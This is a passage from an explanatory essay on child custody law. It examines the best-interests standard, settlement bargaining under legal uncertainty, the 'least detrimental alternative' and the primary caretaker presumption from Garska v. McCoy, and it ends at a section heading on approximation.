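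The dispute matters less to the argument about best interests than its prominence suggests. A judge who wrongly disbelieves a mother has made a mistake of fact, which a court applying a harm threshold could also make.

### Asking a psychologist

When parents give conflicting accounts, judges often order a psychological evaluation of the family. Emery, Otto and O'Donohue reviewed these evaluations in 2005 and, according to the editorial *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, considered standard measures of intelligence, personality and emotional state wholly inappropriate for them. Psychologists had also designed measures specifically for custody cases, but none had been proven to predict a child's well-being with one parent rather than the other. Two evaluators could therefore get the same score on the same test and still be unable to tell the judge where the child would do better.

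Later evidence gives some reason to worry about experts' influence. Meier and colleagues found that mothers did worse, and the gap between mothers and fathers was wider, when the court had appointed a custody evaluator or a guardian ad litem (someone who looks after the child's interests in the lawsuit). The appointment may not be the cause, because a judge who already doubts a mother's story has more reason to appoint an expert.

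### Can a computer predict the verdict?

If judges had nothing to guide them, nobody could predict their decisions. In *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody*, Muñoz Soro and Serrano-Cinca trained a neural network on Spanish rulings from a set of 1,884 and tested it on later ones. The network predicted whether the court would order joint or sole custody with more than 85 percent accuracy, using eight factors that included the child's opinion, the parents' relationship and any psychologist's report.

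This is less impressive than it sounds. The rulings were on appeals, and the appealing parent won only 17.8 percent of the time. Predicting that every appeal would fail would have been right in about 82 percent of cases.

The judges' written reasons also made the outcome easier for the network to predict. To measure each factor, the researchers counted the points in the judgment where it favored joint custody and subtracted those where it favored sole custody. These measurements therefore reflected the facts as the judge had presented them when justifying the decision. A mother wondering whether to sue has no judgment to draw on. A language model that read judgments with only the verdict removed would have the same advantage as the network.

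Even if a program could accurately predict verdicts from what parents know beforehand, that wouldn't prove that the standard determines them, just as the predictability of the Missouri decisions of 1938 didn't prove it. In the relocation experiment, more than four in five New York judges refused the move, while nearly three in four judges in Denver allowed the mother to move, although the American judges had all read the same materials. A program could have predicted these decisions fairly well from which conference the judge was attending, but the conference had nothing to do with what was best for the two children.

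### Which families reach a judge

Any study of court decisions also has to allow for the selection effect, the tendency of obvious cases to settle and close ones to reach a judge.

Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *The Judging Game*, worked out how far the effect could go. In their model, a plaintiff stands to gain an amount *V* from winning, the defendant stands to lose the same amount, and a trial costs each of them *C*. If the plaintiff thinks she will win with probability *p*, a trial is worth *pV* − *C* to her. If the defendant puts her chance at *q*, he expects a trial to cost him *qV* + *C*. Any payment between those two sums leaves both of them better off than fighting. They go to court only when no such payment exists, which means that

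(*p* − *q*)*V* > 2*C*.

Two people who agree about the odds therefore always settle. In an easy case, both sides know who has the stronger arguments and expect the judge to see it, so *p* equals *q*. In a hard case, the arguments are evenly balanced, so any slight leaning the judge already has will decide the result, and the two sides may disagree about that leaning. If the plaintiff is certain that the judge favors her (*p* = 1) and the defendant thinks the case is a toss-up (*q* = 0.5), they go to trial if *C* is less than a quarter of *V*.

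So far in the model, only hard cases reach the judge, and studying them wastes her time because she will end up with the opinion she started with. But if litigants learn that she has stopped studying cases, those with hopeless ones will go to court, and she will start making avoidable mistakes. Judges therefore can't keep studying every case or keep studying none, and the model settles at a point where they examine the merits some of the time and a few easy cases still come to court.

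At that point, judges study the merits with probability 1 − 4*C*/*V*, so if a trial costs each side (*C*) 5 percent of what is at stake (*V*), they study 80 percent of their cases. If few judges are biased, the share of easy cases in court is 2*E*/*D*, where *E* is the effort of studying a case and *D* is how much a judge minds making an avoidable mistake. When studying a case is a tenth as unpleasant as getting an easy one wrong, 20 percent of the cases in court are easy.

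The second formula doesn't include the share of *all* disputes that are easy. In this example, 80 percent of the cases in court are hard whether the law gives a clear answer in 95 percent of disputes or in only 30 percent. A clearer law reduces the number of trials, but the remaining trials look just as arbitrary. We would therefore expect near-random verdicts in custody trials if the best-interests standard were empty, but also if it worked well for nearly everyone. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) quotes Sandroni's optimistic version of this point: "The more arbitrariness, the better the system is."

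The model fits custody disputes imperfectly. Katz and Sandroni mainly had appeals in mind, where both sides know all the arguments, and they assumed that the loser could pay the winner to settle. Parents can trade money for time with a child, but many would be ashamed to, and some won't at any price. Katz and Sandroni also accept that overconfident litigants, or people who want a court to vindicate them, may bring easy cases to trial. Both kinds of litigant are common in divorce. Family courts therefore probably hear more easy cases than the model implies, and a judge who decides those at random can't be excused on the ground that they were hard.

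Selection also doesn't excuse bias. In the model, a judge with a slight leaning towards mothers will choose the mother in every evenly balanced case. The gender gaps in the experiments could come from quite mild prejudices that would make no difference in an easy case. But parents in close cases are the ones who go to trial, and a father's loss of his daughter is no less serious because the prejudice behind it was mild.

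Experiments with invented cases avoid the selection effect because there are no parents deciding whether to settle. But researchers choose the cases, and they have reason to leave out disputes that every judge would decide the same way, since those are useless for detecting bias. To measure how often the standard fails, researchers would need to draw files at random from all separating families, including those who settled, and give each file to several judges. Swapping the mother's and father's roles in half the copies would show any prejudice the judges share about mothers or fathers.

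## What does an uncertain standard do to parents who settle out of court?

Parents who settle never find out how a judge would have decided their case, but their guesses can still affect the terms they accept. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, argued that the main function of modern divorce law is to give couples a framework for making their own arrangements.

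The law let courts reject parents' agreement about custody, or reopen it at any time until the child grew up, but judges had little time or information to check what parents had agreed. Uncontested divorce hearings in Connecticut took four minutes on average, and a study found that English courts changed where the child would live in only 0.6 percent of uncontested cases.

Mnookin and Kornhauser thought judges were right to leave parents' agreements alone, because parents know more about their child than a judge does and an agreement damages the child's relationships less than a trial with a winner and a loser. They wanted courts to overrule an agreement only if it fell below the minimum standards that neglect laws impose on every family. This is in effect a harm threshold for reviewing settlements. It can't decide cases where parents don't agree, so the law still needs a test for those,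 and that test influences how other parents negotiate.

### What each parent can bargain with

The legal test matters in negotiations because it determines what each parent will get if the talks fail. Suppose the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. No mother would then accept an offer she considered worse. She might still agree to less time with the child in return for more money or because she wanted time to herself.

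The bargain also depends on what the parents want. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, but tastes in childcare vary. A father may love reading bedtime stories but hate shopping for school clothes, and some parents would pay to have less to do with their children. Some will spend their savings on a hopeless custody fight to punish the other parent, while others offer more support than any court would order.

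Under the best-interests standard, parents often can't predict what a court would do, so their attitudes to risk also affect what they will settle for. Suppose a parent can choose between a guaranteed half of the child's time and a coin toss for all of it. A risk-neutral parent has no preference. A risk-averse parent would accept less than half to avoid the toss, and a parent who likes risk would choose the toss.

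Trials are expensive and distressing, so the parent who is better able to bear the expense and strain has an advantage. Parents can also bluff. A father who doesn't want custody may demand it anyway, hoping the mother will accept less money if he drops the claim. Mnookin and Kornhauser thought vague standards made these problems worse, because parents need a lawyer just to learn how strong their position is, and a wide range of possible rulings gives a skilled negotiator more to win.

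### A bargain in numbers

Suppose parents A and B each value having custody at $100,000. Each has an even chance of winning at trial and would spend $10,000 on it. A trial is then worth $40,000 to each parent (0.5 × $100,000 − $10,000). If A keeps the child and pays B to settle, B will insist on at least $40,000, and A will pay no more than $60,000, which would leave A with the same $40,000 as a trial. Any payment between those limits is better for both than a trial.

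Suppose A is so afraid of losing the child that A values a trial at only 20. A will pay up to 80, while B will still accept 40. If the parents usually split the difference, A pays 60 instead of 50, although A's chance of winning hasn't changed.

| Situation | Least B will accept | Most A will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance, both neutral to risk | 40 | 60 |
| Even chance, A fears losing | 40 | 80 |
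| Even chance, both neutral to risk, A values custody at 140 | 40 | 80 |
| A clear rule gives A the child | 0 | 10 |

If a clear rule favors A, A would win in court and have 90 left after costs, so A will pay at most 10 to avoid a trial. B would lose and be 10 worse off, so B's threat to sue isn't credible and A may well pay nothing.

Critics say the best-interests standard lets one parent profit from the other's attachment to the child. The parent who has done most of the caring is often the one who can least bear to lose, so she gives up money to avoid gambling on a trial. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this "a peculiarly ironic and tragic result", since most people would expect a good parent to refuse to gamble with the relationship. The table shows that a parent who isn't afraid of risk also gives up money if she values custody more. The child may suffer too, because if A pays 60 to keep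 the child, A has 60 less to spend in the home where the child lives.

A clear rule protects only the parent it favors. If the rule gave the child to B, A would have to pay between 90 and 110 to keep the child, much more than under the uncertain standard. People who want a rule that favors the main carer therefore need to defend their choice of parent as well as the clarity of the rule. Mnookin and Kornhauser also considered a rule that split the child's time equally. It would spare a fearful parent the gamble, but they thought it would probably be disastrous for a court to impose it on parents who couldn't cooperate.

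### Do parents trade money for custody?

Mnookin and the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby looked for such trades in *Dividing the Child* (1992). They followed about 1,100 families who had filed for divorce in two California counties in 1984 and 1985, and last interviewed the parents about three and a half years after they separated. Teitelbaum (1994) reports in *Divorce, Custody, Gender, and the Limits of Law* that half of the 933 cases that reached a final decree were uncontested, and that the parents settled another 30 percent by negotiation. Most of the rest ended after mediation or a custody evaluation, and judges decided only 14 cases, or 1.5 percent.

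Many of the parents disagreed about custody. While 82 percent of mothers wanted sole custody, only 29 percent of fathers wanted the mother to have it. If mothers were accepting less support in exchange for custody, those in the most intense legal disputes should have received less. Maccoby and Mnookin found no significant link between the level of legal conflict over custody and the amount of support, whether or not alimony was included. They suggested that California's child-support schedules and marital property rules left parents little room to bargain over money.

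Parents in serious disputes tended to compromise by agreeing to joint physical custody, but in many of these families the children actually lived with their mother.

In 2014 Mnookin still saw no evidence that fathers reduced the support they paid by fighting over custody, at least where support guidelines were reasonably precise. But the families in the study had about twice the average income of Californian families with children. Teitelbaum thought the findings were most convincing for the middle class, and poorer mothers may be under more pressure.

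In *Lurking in the Shadow*, Altman raised a more serious objection, that conflict may not be a good sign of threats. A mother who gives in immediately may have a quiet divorce on bad terms. If she gives in before anyone files, the court papers will show two parents who agree. Maccoby and Mnookin had also found that only 10 percent of fathers and 7 percent of mothers requested more time with their children than they said they wanted, but Altman pointed out that parents would be embarrassed to admit not wanting that time.

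Altman surveyed family lawyers in California and published the results in 1995. In the previous year, 61 percent had seen the other side threaten to litigate over custody unless their client agreed to a favorable financial settlement. On average, such threats occurred in 13 percent of their cases. In another 8.4 percent, clients accepted worse financial terms to get more time with the child without a clear threat. Altman concluded that parents felt pressure to trade money for time with their children in more than 20 percent of divorces.

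Both mothers and fathers faced threats, but mothers did more often. Of the lawyers who had seen threats, 55 percent said the targets were mostly or only women, 16 percent said mostly or only men, and the rest said both equally. A father who wants more than the usual visits can also be made to pay for the extra visits.

This is good evidence that parents feel pressure, but weaker evidence of how much money they lose. Altman didn't ask how often threats succeeded. Lawyers also can't always tell why a client accepts a poor offer, and they may miss threats that parents make in private.

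His survey suggests that support schedules may not prevent trades. The lawyers who commented on the subject said that parents mainly traded child support. Under California's guidelines, a parent who had the child more of the time paid less, so each extra day was worth money. A precise formula for support gives little protection against these trades if the amount depends on a division of time that nobody can predict.

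Brinig and Alexeev, in *Trading at Divorce*, compared 114 complete files from a county in Wisconsin with 98 from one in Virginia. Wisconsin law presumed joint custody and an equal division of property, while judges in Virginia had much more discretion. In both places, children spent about three-quarters of their time with their mothers. Wives received half of the marital property in Wisconsin but only about 45 percent in Virginia, as one would expect if uncertainty weakened their position. Yet within each state, wives who settled and had most of the child's time did at least as well on property as those who settled and had half, so there was no sign that they had given up property for the extra time.

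The gap between the states is hard to interpret. Virginia courts often awarded long-term alimony, which may have made up for some of the lost property, and they could hold a spouse's misconduct against her. They also gave mothers primary custody in nearly every case. When local lawyers can predict the result, as Schneider thought they often could, the parent likely to lose has much less leverage. In the example above, if A has a 90 percent chance of winning and both parents are risk-neutral, A will pay at most 20. But Brinig and Alexeev believed that even a small chance of losing a child could be so terrible that a mother would give up money to avoid it.

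### Does uncertainty encourage settlement?

Uncertainty can also help parents agree. If B also fears losing and values the trial at only 20, B will accept as little as 20, and A will still pay up to 80. The range of acceptable payments is three times as wide as when both were neutral to risk, and its midpoint is still 50. Equal fear makes a deal easier without favoring either parent, but the bargaining becomes unfair when one is more afraid than the other.

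The wider range depends on both parents judging their chances realistically. If each expects a 70 percent chance of winning, a trial seems worth 60 to each. A will pay no more than 40 and B will demand at least 60, so they will go to court. Katz and Sandroni's model has the same condition for a trial. Elster pointed out that the best-interests standard lets both parents believe they might win, and Mnookin wrote in 2014 that the uncertainty might lead to more litigation.

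The Virginia and Wisconsin figures fit that prediction. Parents filed pre-trial motions in about 20 percent of the Virginia cases and 5.5 percent of the Wisconsin ones, and trials were also more common in Virginia. Brinig and Alexeev preferred a different explanation: most Wisconsin fathers didn't want half of the child's time, so they couldn't convincingly threaten to go to a court that would award it. On this view, parents settle when both dislike what the court would order, so a clear but unwelcome rule will keep them out of court. The two counties have too many legal differences to show which explanation is right.

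### Mediators and evaluators

Many parents now negotiate with a mediator, a neutral person who helps them reach their own agreement. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Best-Interests Standard*, Singer (2014) argues that the standard encouraged this shift to mediation because it calls for plans about a child's future that parents are better placed than judges to make.

Mediation also tends to leave lawyers out. Many mediators discourage them from attending, and according to research that Singer cites, at least one side has no lawyer in about 80 percent of American family cases. A mother who wrongly believes that she has only an even chance of keeping her child will concede as much in a settlement as if that were her real chance.

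Some parents may hardly consider the law at all. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* used interviews with a small group of divorced people to examine whether the law's influence depends on how a parent frames a claim, how lawyers are involved and whom the parent asks for information. For *Participation and Flexibility in Informal Processes*, Erlanger, Chambliss and Melli interviewed the parties and lawyers in 25 divorces that were settled informally. Most of these settlements reflected unequal money, support or emotional stamina, and child support often depended on which parent was more impatient to finish the divorce. A clearer custody rule would do little for a parent who gives in because she is exhausted.

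Mediators could make it harder for parents to trade money against time with the child by keeping money out of the discussion. Several people told Altman that California's custody mediators did this. Mediators might also encourage trading, since they are trained to look for compromises. Altman summarizes an earlier study by Jessica Pearson and Nancy Thoennes, in which about one in five people who used mediation felt pressure to make such a trade. They blamed lawyers and former spouses more than mediators.

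Custody evaluators affect bargaining more directly. Mnookin noted in 2014 that psychologists' evaluations increasingly served to push parents towards settlement before a judge heard the case. An evaluation can reduce the parents' uncertainty about the verdict without telling them anything reliable about the child's future. If both parents are risk-neutral and the report leads them to put A's chance of winning at 80 percent, A will pay between $10,000 and $30,000 to keep the child. If the report favors B and A's chance falls to 20 percent, A will pay between $70,000 and $90,000. The psychologist's opinion shifts the payment range by $60,000, and if the parents settle, nobody will cross-examine the psychologist about that opinion.

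## Does asking for the "least detrimental alternative" solve the problem?

In *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973), the lawyer Joseph Goldstein, the psychoanalyst Anna Freud and the psychiatrist Albert Solnit tried to repair the best-interests standard by asking judges to look for the "least detrimental alternative" instead. This meant the placement that does the child least damage, judged by short-term prediction and the child's sense of time. The book greatly influenced courts and social workers, and Mnookin drew on it heavily in 1975.

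### The psychological parent

The book's central idea is the psychological parent, the adult whom the child has come to see as a parent through daily care. Wald (1980), in *Thinking About Public Policy Toward Abuse and Neglect of Children*, explains that besides feeding and washing the child, this adult must provide comfort, affection and stimulation, so that the child feels wanted. Through this relationship the child gains self-esteem, learns to control her impulses and becomes able to form other attachments. A psychological parent can be a foster parent or a grandmother, but not a biological parent who is never there.

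Goldstein, Freud and Solnit concluded that courts should avoid breaking this bond and should follow the child's sense of time. A few months may mean little to a busy judge, but the authors believed that infants and toddlers lose their connection with an absent parent within days. Buss notes that they also believed a young child can become attached to a new carer within a year.

They also wanted courts to recognize their limits. A judge can move a child to another home, but she can't make the adults there love the child or adjust the arrangement as the child grows. Since nobody can reliably predict the child's distant future, they thought judges should consider only short-term effects.

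### Why change "best" to "least detrimental"?

By the time a court has to choose a home for a child, something has usually gone wrong already. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit thought the word "best" encouraged judges to overestimate how much good they could do, when every option, and the court case itself, would do some damage. Judges who accepted this would act faster and concentrate on saving what they could.

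The new wording was also meant to keep attention on the child. In *Interview with Joseph Goldstein*, Goldstein (1984) said that one set of parents would probably be disappointed whatever the court decided, and that the purpose was to serve the child. Strauss and Strauss (1974), in their review of the book, agreed that the law's "best interests" language was partly "camouflage" for rules that mostly served the competing adults.

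But new wording alone can't change the result. In the earlier worked example, a thriving child scored 10, so we can measure the damage a placement does by how far its score falls short of 10. For the judge who values an adequate life at 4, the shortfall is 3.8 for parent A and 4.0 for parent B, so she chooses A. For her colleague who values it at 6, the shortfalls are 3.2 and 3.0, so he chooses B. Both make the same choice as under the best-interests standard, because the home with the highest score always has the smallest shortfall.

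Mnookin made the same point without using arithmetic. He saw no more agreement about what is "least detrimental" than about what is "best", and he didn't think the new test was better.

Any improvement must therefore come from the instructions that accompany the phrase, which are to preserve continuity, decide quickly and ignore the distant future. Ignoring the distant future does make prediction easier, but it is also a value judgment, because it gives no weight to the child's prospects at thirty.

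### A foster child whose parents want her back

Suppose a girl enters foster care at age one because her parents are addicted to drugs. Four years later they have recovered and ask for her back. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, the law traditionally presumed in favor of biological parents in disputes with other people. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would leave the girl with her foster parents. She has spent most of her life with them, and anyone can predict that losing them would hurt her. The judge doesn't need to compare the two homes' schools or decide which couple would raise a more successful adult.

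The judge does need to know who the psychological parent is, and Buss points out that finding out can require the sort of case-by-case inquiry that Mnookin distrusted. The 1973 book accepted such inquiries, but the 1979 book replaced them with fixed periods. It would presume that a carer had become the psychological parent after 12 months with a child who was under three when placed, or 24 months with an older child. It allowed special hearings for older children who had lived with their parents for a long time before the placement.

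The girl's case is easy under this rule, but time is an imperfect guide to attachment. Besharov's (1981) review, *Before the Best Interests of the Child*, cited *In re Sanjivini K.* (1979), about a girl who had spent twelve years in foster care. Her mother's regular visits had kept their relationship alive, and one judge thought the girl would probably cope well with going home.

The rule also ignores how the child came to live with the carer. A mother who leaves her son with a neighbor for two years while she works in another city could lose him if the neighbor refuses to give him back. Besharov thought this would hurt poor and minority families most, because they often rely on such arrangements. Wald was also more reluctant to end the rights of parents who had placed their child voluntarily. Even if an agency was wrong to remove a child, the rule favors leaving her with the carer once enough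 time has passed. That may still be the right result for the child, but her parents have good reason to resent it.

### Two parents with equally strong ties

The divorcing couple in the first example have both cared for their seven-year-old every day, so both are psychological parents. Continuity with one means less continuity with the other, and the child will miss whichever parent she sees less. The child's sense of time is a reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't favor either parent.

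Mnookin observed that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's guidelines help only when one claimant is a psychological stranger to the child, which was already an easy case. The three themselves suggested drawing lots to choose between two equally acceptable parents.

They also proposed that the parent with custody should decide whether the other parent could visit. They believed that children struggle to keep up relationships with two adults who are hostile to each other or compete for the child's loyalty, and that courts are too clumsy to manage such relationships. Many reviewers objected. If the mother gets custody and refuses all visits, the seven-year-old loses a psychological parent, which is the injury the theory was supposed to prevent.

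The proposal would also make custody fights more desperate. A parent who fears losing would pay even more to avoid a trial if the loser might never see the child again. The winner could demand money for each visit.

### Does the evidence support the theory?

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit based their theory on psychoanalysis and clinical experience. Waters and Noyes (1984) wrote in *Psychological Parenting vs. Attachment Theory* that it wasn't literally a theory and wasn't closely tied to the major research of its day. They warned in their subtitle of "doing the right things for the wrong reasons".

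Wald found that no expert disputed a child's need for some lasting attachment. The research that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit cited showed that separation distresses children, sometimes for as long as six months, and that children do badly in institutions where their carers keep changing. It didn't show that continuity matters more than everything else. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter reported in 1972 that many children form several attachments, or go through a separation without lasting harm. Goldstein and his coauthors replied that such researchers put too much weight on the resilience of children's intellectual abilities. Wald answered that Rutter had also considered delinquency, mental health and behavior in adulthood.

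Later attachment research supports part of the theory. In *Attachment Goes to Court* (2021), Tommie Forslund, Pehr Granqvist and many other attachment researchers agreed that children need familiar, non-abusive carers and benefit from continuity of good-enough care. This favors leaving the foster child where she is. But they also held that children benefit from a network of attachment relationships, which counts against letting one parent end the other's visits. They advised against using measures of attachment quality to decide individual custody cases. On that advice, a judge would not settle the divorcing couple's dispute by asking a psychologist which parent the child is more securely attached to.

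### The 1979 book and its narrow grounds

The first book was mostly about how to choose a placement when a court already had to place the child. In *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979), the same authors asked what the state must prove before a court may consider the child's best interests. They believed that young children need to see their parents as all-powerful. According to Taub (1984), they thought that state intrusion always damages a child's development, and this supported people who opposed removing children by force. The authors applied the argument even to investigations and supervision at home.

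They also had reasons that did not depend on child psychology. They wanted laws that would limit the damage even if the child-protection system worked at its worst. Vague neglect laws don't give parents fair warning, and they let officials impose their own preferences on poor and minority families.

They would still have let courts act when separating parents couldn't agree, when parents wanted to give up a child, or when a long-term carer claimed one. Otherwise, they allowed intervention to protect a child on only four main grounds:

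- The parents have died or disappeared without arranging for the child's care.
- A criminal court has convicted a parent of a sexual offense against the child, or acquitted the parent because of insanity.
- A parent has seriously injured the child or tried to, or the parents have repeatedly failed to prevent such injuries.
- The parents refuse medical care without which the child will die. Doctors must agree that the treatment is appropriate and not experimental, and it must offer a chance of normal healthy growth or a life worth living.

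(A draft statute in the book added parents' refusal to obey general laws on immunization, schooling and child labor.)

Under these rules, the underfed toddler would stay at home without state supervision unless he had repeatedly suffered serious injury. The court could order treatment for the seriously ill girl only if she would otherwise die. Besharov objected that parents could refuse an operation that would save a child's sight. Douglas Diekema's later harm threshold for medical decisions doesn't require a risk of death. In sexual abuse cases, the state would usually have to wait until a criminal trial ended to protect the child.

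The most serious gap was emotional harm. The authors accepted that emotional disorders gravely threaten children, but they thought "emotional neglect" was too hard to define, to trace to the parents and to treat. Besharov answered that omitting it would exclude even the plainest cases, such as children locked in closets or tied to bedposts for days. The difficulty of classifying other cases is a poor reason to ignore these.

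Wald also found the two books inconsistent. The 1973 book insisted that physical care alone doesn't make someone a psychological parent, but the 1979 book protected nearly every parent who had physical care of a child. Yet studies suggested that many neglectful parents were too withdrawn, ill or addicted to give the affection the theory required. If a child has no psychological parent at home, the harm of separating her from one can't justify leaving her there.

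He knew of no data showing that supervision at home generally harms children. The evidence on foster care was mixed. One study followed about 600 foster children in New York for five years, and many of those who stayed in care seemed to be doing better at the end than those who had gone home. This doesn't prove that foster care was better for them, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

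### Wald and the Juvenile Justice Standards

Wald was himself skeptical of state intervention and had proposed limits on it in articles including *State Intervention on Behalf of "Neglected" Children* (1976). He and Robert Burt then drafted the IJA-ABA Joint Commission on Juvenile Justice Standards' *Standards Relating to Abuse and Neglect*, a set of model rules for American lawmakers. The rules included an early version of a harm threshold. The state could intervene by force only if a child had suffered serious harm or was very likely to suffer it soon, and only for kinds of harm where intervention would usually do more good than harm.

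| Kind of harm | Goldstein, Freud and Solnit, 1979 | The Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Injury by a parent | Serious injury, or an attempt to cause it | Serious injury, or a substantial risk of it |
| Neglect or a dangerous home | Repeated failure to prevent serious injury | Serious physical harm, or a substantial risk of it |
| Emotional harm | Never enough | Serious, clinically visible damage, if the parents won't provide treatment |
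| Sexual abuse | Only after a criminal trial | Abuse by a parent, or by others if the parents should have known and did nothing |
| Refused medical care | Only to prevent death | To prevent death, disfigurement or serious impairment |

The Standards also covered children whose parents encouraged them to commit crimes. Besides proof of harm, the court had to find that the particular child needed its intervention. To remove a child, it then had to find that removal was necessary to protect her from the specific harm that had brought the case to court. The Standards rejected "best interests" as the test for removal.

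The court would ask whether hunger or lack of supervision put the toddler at substantial risk of serious physical harm. If so, but a daily visit from a homemaker would keep him safe, he would stay at home. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit treated such a visit as itself a threat to the child. Besharov objected mainly that each of their grounds for intervention permitted everything from counseling to the permanent loss of parental rights. A single threshold for such different measures will be too strict for the mild ones or too loose for the severe ones.

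The drafters of the Standards admitted that their rules would sometimes be worse for a particular child, but defended the rules as better for most children. Their threshold therefore served what Buss calls the best-interests principle, even though it took much of the best-interests standard away from judges.

Their rules were much narrower than the law of the time. A survey of state laws in the U.S. Department of Justice's *A Comparative Analysis of Standards and State Practices* (1977) lists sixteen states where a family's destitution could bring a child under a court's authority. But the American Bar Association's House of Delegates sent the abuse and neglect volume back for revision. *Juvenile Justice Standards Annotated* (Shepherd, 1996) reports that the project ended in 1981, before the delegates could vote on the new version. *Finally Time for Realistic and Determinate Standards in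 Family Court* (Gupta-Kagan, 2017) still described the standards that family courts apply as broad and vague.

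## Can firmer rules replace best interests in custody law?

A court can use a harm threshold to decide when it may take a child from her home, but not to choose between two divorcing parents. Suppose the divorcing parents of a five-year-old girl each want her to live mainly with them. Parent A has done 70 percent of the daily care and parent B 30 percent, and neither has ever endangered her. A judge applying the threshold would find no serious harm in either home, and so would have no basis under that test for choosing between them.

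In many custody disputes, as Mnookin pointed out, neither parent endangers the child. If both parents had together refused a doctor's advice, a finding that the child was not in danger would end the case, because their decision would stand. In a custody dispute, the parents have made no joint decision, so if the judge declines to intervene, the child stays with whoever happens to have her that night.

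Reformers have therefore proposed rules that use a harm test to exclude unfit parents and then add a simple way to choose between fit ones. These rules give very different results for this family.

| Rule | What the judge has to find out | Result for the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Primary caretaker presumption | Which parent clearly did most of the care | Lives with A, visits B |
| Approximation | Each parent's share of the care | About ten nights in fourteen with A, four with B |
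| Presumption of equal time | Whether there is enough evidence against an equal split | Seven nights with each |
| Drawing lots | Nothing more | Lives with A or B, with equal chances |

### The primary caretaker presumption

Gwendolyn McCoy was 15 when she became pregnant by Michael Garska. He gave her no support during the pregnancy. He first visited the baby after learning that McCoy's grandparents planned to adopt the boy, which would let a miners' insurance scheme pay the child's hospital bills. Garska then began sending $15 a week and sued for custody. The trial judge gave him the child, reasoning in part that he was better educated and more intelligent than McCoy, had a better appearance, and had "a somewhat better command of the English language".

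In *Michael Garska v. Gwendolyn McCoy* (1981), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia reversed that decision and held that a young child should go to the primary caretaker, the parent who had mainly cared for the child before the proceedings began, as long as that parent is fit. The court listed ten kinds of work for judges to consider, including cooking, bathing, buying and washing clothes, taking the child to the doctor, getting up at night and teaching the child to read.

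Only a year earlier, the state legislature had abolished the presumption in favor of mothers and told judges to decide "solely for the best interest of the children". The court held that its new rule served children's best interests. It acknowledged that the rule was arbitrary, and said it would not have adopted such a rule if it believed that full hearings between two fit parents placed children more intelligently. It also wanted to stop parents from using custody threats to bargain over money.

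Mercer (1997), in *The Ethics of Judicial Decision-Making Regarding Custody of Minor Children*, describes how judges were supposed to apply the rule:

1. The judge hears from the parents, relatives, teachers and neighbors about who did the work. Richard Neely, who wrote the *Garska* opinion, thought this would usually take less than an hour and no experts.
2. If one parent is clearly the primary caretaker, the judge checks only whether that parent is fit. A fit parent feeds, clothes, houses and supervises the child adequately, avoids abuse and extreme discipline, and doesn't behave immorally in ways that harm the child.
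3. If neither parent clearly did most of the work, the judge goes back to the best-interests standard.

The presumption is strongest for children under about six. A judge may give weight to the wishes of an older child who is mature enough to have a sensible opinion, and a child of 14 can choose either parent if that parent is fit.

Parent A would almost certainly win under this rule. It wouldn't matter that B is a better cook or has a larger house, or that B did 30 percent of the work rather than 5 percent. But if the split had been 55 to 45, A might well have had no presumption. The rule therefore doesn't help courts choose between parents who shared the care almost equally, which is among the hardest choices they face.

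#### West Virginia and Minnesota

Neely wrote a few years later that the rule had "tremendously" reduced custody litigation in West Virginia. This was a judge's impression of his own rule, and Mercer thought the literature still lacked an analysis of how judges applied it.

The decisions she collected show what parents could still dispute under the presumption. In one family the mother had been the main carer for six years and the father for one, and the court held that the length of time didn't settle who got the presumption. Under *Garska*, judges were to look at the period before the parents' troubles began, but under a later case they were to consider the child's whole life. Judges also stretched the fitness test, and by 1989 the state's highest court was warning that the exception for unfit parents might override the rule.

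A few years later, Justice Margaret Workman complained of the rule's "erosion" in her dissent in *Patricia Ann S. v. James Daniel S.*, available from the West Virginia courts (2023). In her view, the majority had let an abusive father have custody and so implicitly approved of spousal abuse.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota adopted a similar presumption in *Marriage of Pikula v. Pikula* (1985). The trial judge had given a father custody of his two young children, largely because his extended family was stable. The supreme court held that if a child is too young to express a preference, the primary caretaker should have custody unless he or she is unfit.

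Some trial judges disliked the result. In a case that reached the Minnesota Court of Appeals (1987), the judge concluded that a boy called Garrick would have much more stability with his father, who would also keep the mother closely involved. He gave custody to the mother anyway, because he believed *Pikula* required it. In *Marriage of Goose v. Goose* (1987), before the same court, a parent argued that the child's best interests should override the caretaker rule. The court called this a profound question but answered that, under *Pikula*, the two were "not inconsistent".

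That answer may be right about children in general, but a rule that works well for most children can still send Garrick to the wrong parent. However, Garrick's judge relied on the kind of forecast that critics of best interests distrust, and the expert whose advice he accepted may have been wrong.

The Minnesota experiment lasted about four years. The state supreme court retreated from it in 1988, and in 1989 the legislature made primary caretaking one factor among many and forbade judges to rely exclusively on any single factor. In *Maxfield v. Maxfield* (1990), the trial judge had found that the mother was the primary parent but still gave the father custody, holding that the presumption didn't apply because at least one of the children was old enough to have a meaningful preference. The supreme court's opinion seemed to revive the caretaker preference slightly, and the legislature responded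 within months by banning its use as a presumption.

Gary Crippen, a judge on the Minnesota Court of Appeals during these years, found in *Stumbling Beyond Best Interests of the Child* (1990) that the presumption had failed to curb litigation. He blamed a loose definition of caretaking, broad exceptions and weak review by appeal courts. These are faults in how Minnesota wrote and enforced its rule, so a stricter version might have worked better. But four years is a short test, and West Virginia, which kept the rule much longer, also had trouble with exceptions.

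#### Does counting chores miss the point?

Critics object that the rule favors the parent who did more of the daily care and ignores how good each parent is. A father who did 30 percent of the care may have done it better than the mother who did 70 percent. The Minnesota court itself seemed uneasy about this emphasis on quantity in *Maxfield*, where it denied ever intending custody to go to "whomever scored the most points".

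In *Garska*, Neely answered that a judge can find out who cooked dinner but can't measure small differences in ability between two fit parents. He accepted that his rule would be unfair to some parents who had done less of the care, but thought the law always had to choose between unsatisfactory systems and that this one did less damage than an inquiry into everybody's character. His reply is convincing when the two parents are nearly equal. It is less convincing when B is plainly a much better parent and A is just good enough to pass the fitness test, because the rule then ignores information that most people could see and agree on.

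### Approximation

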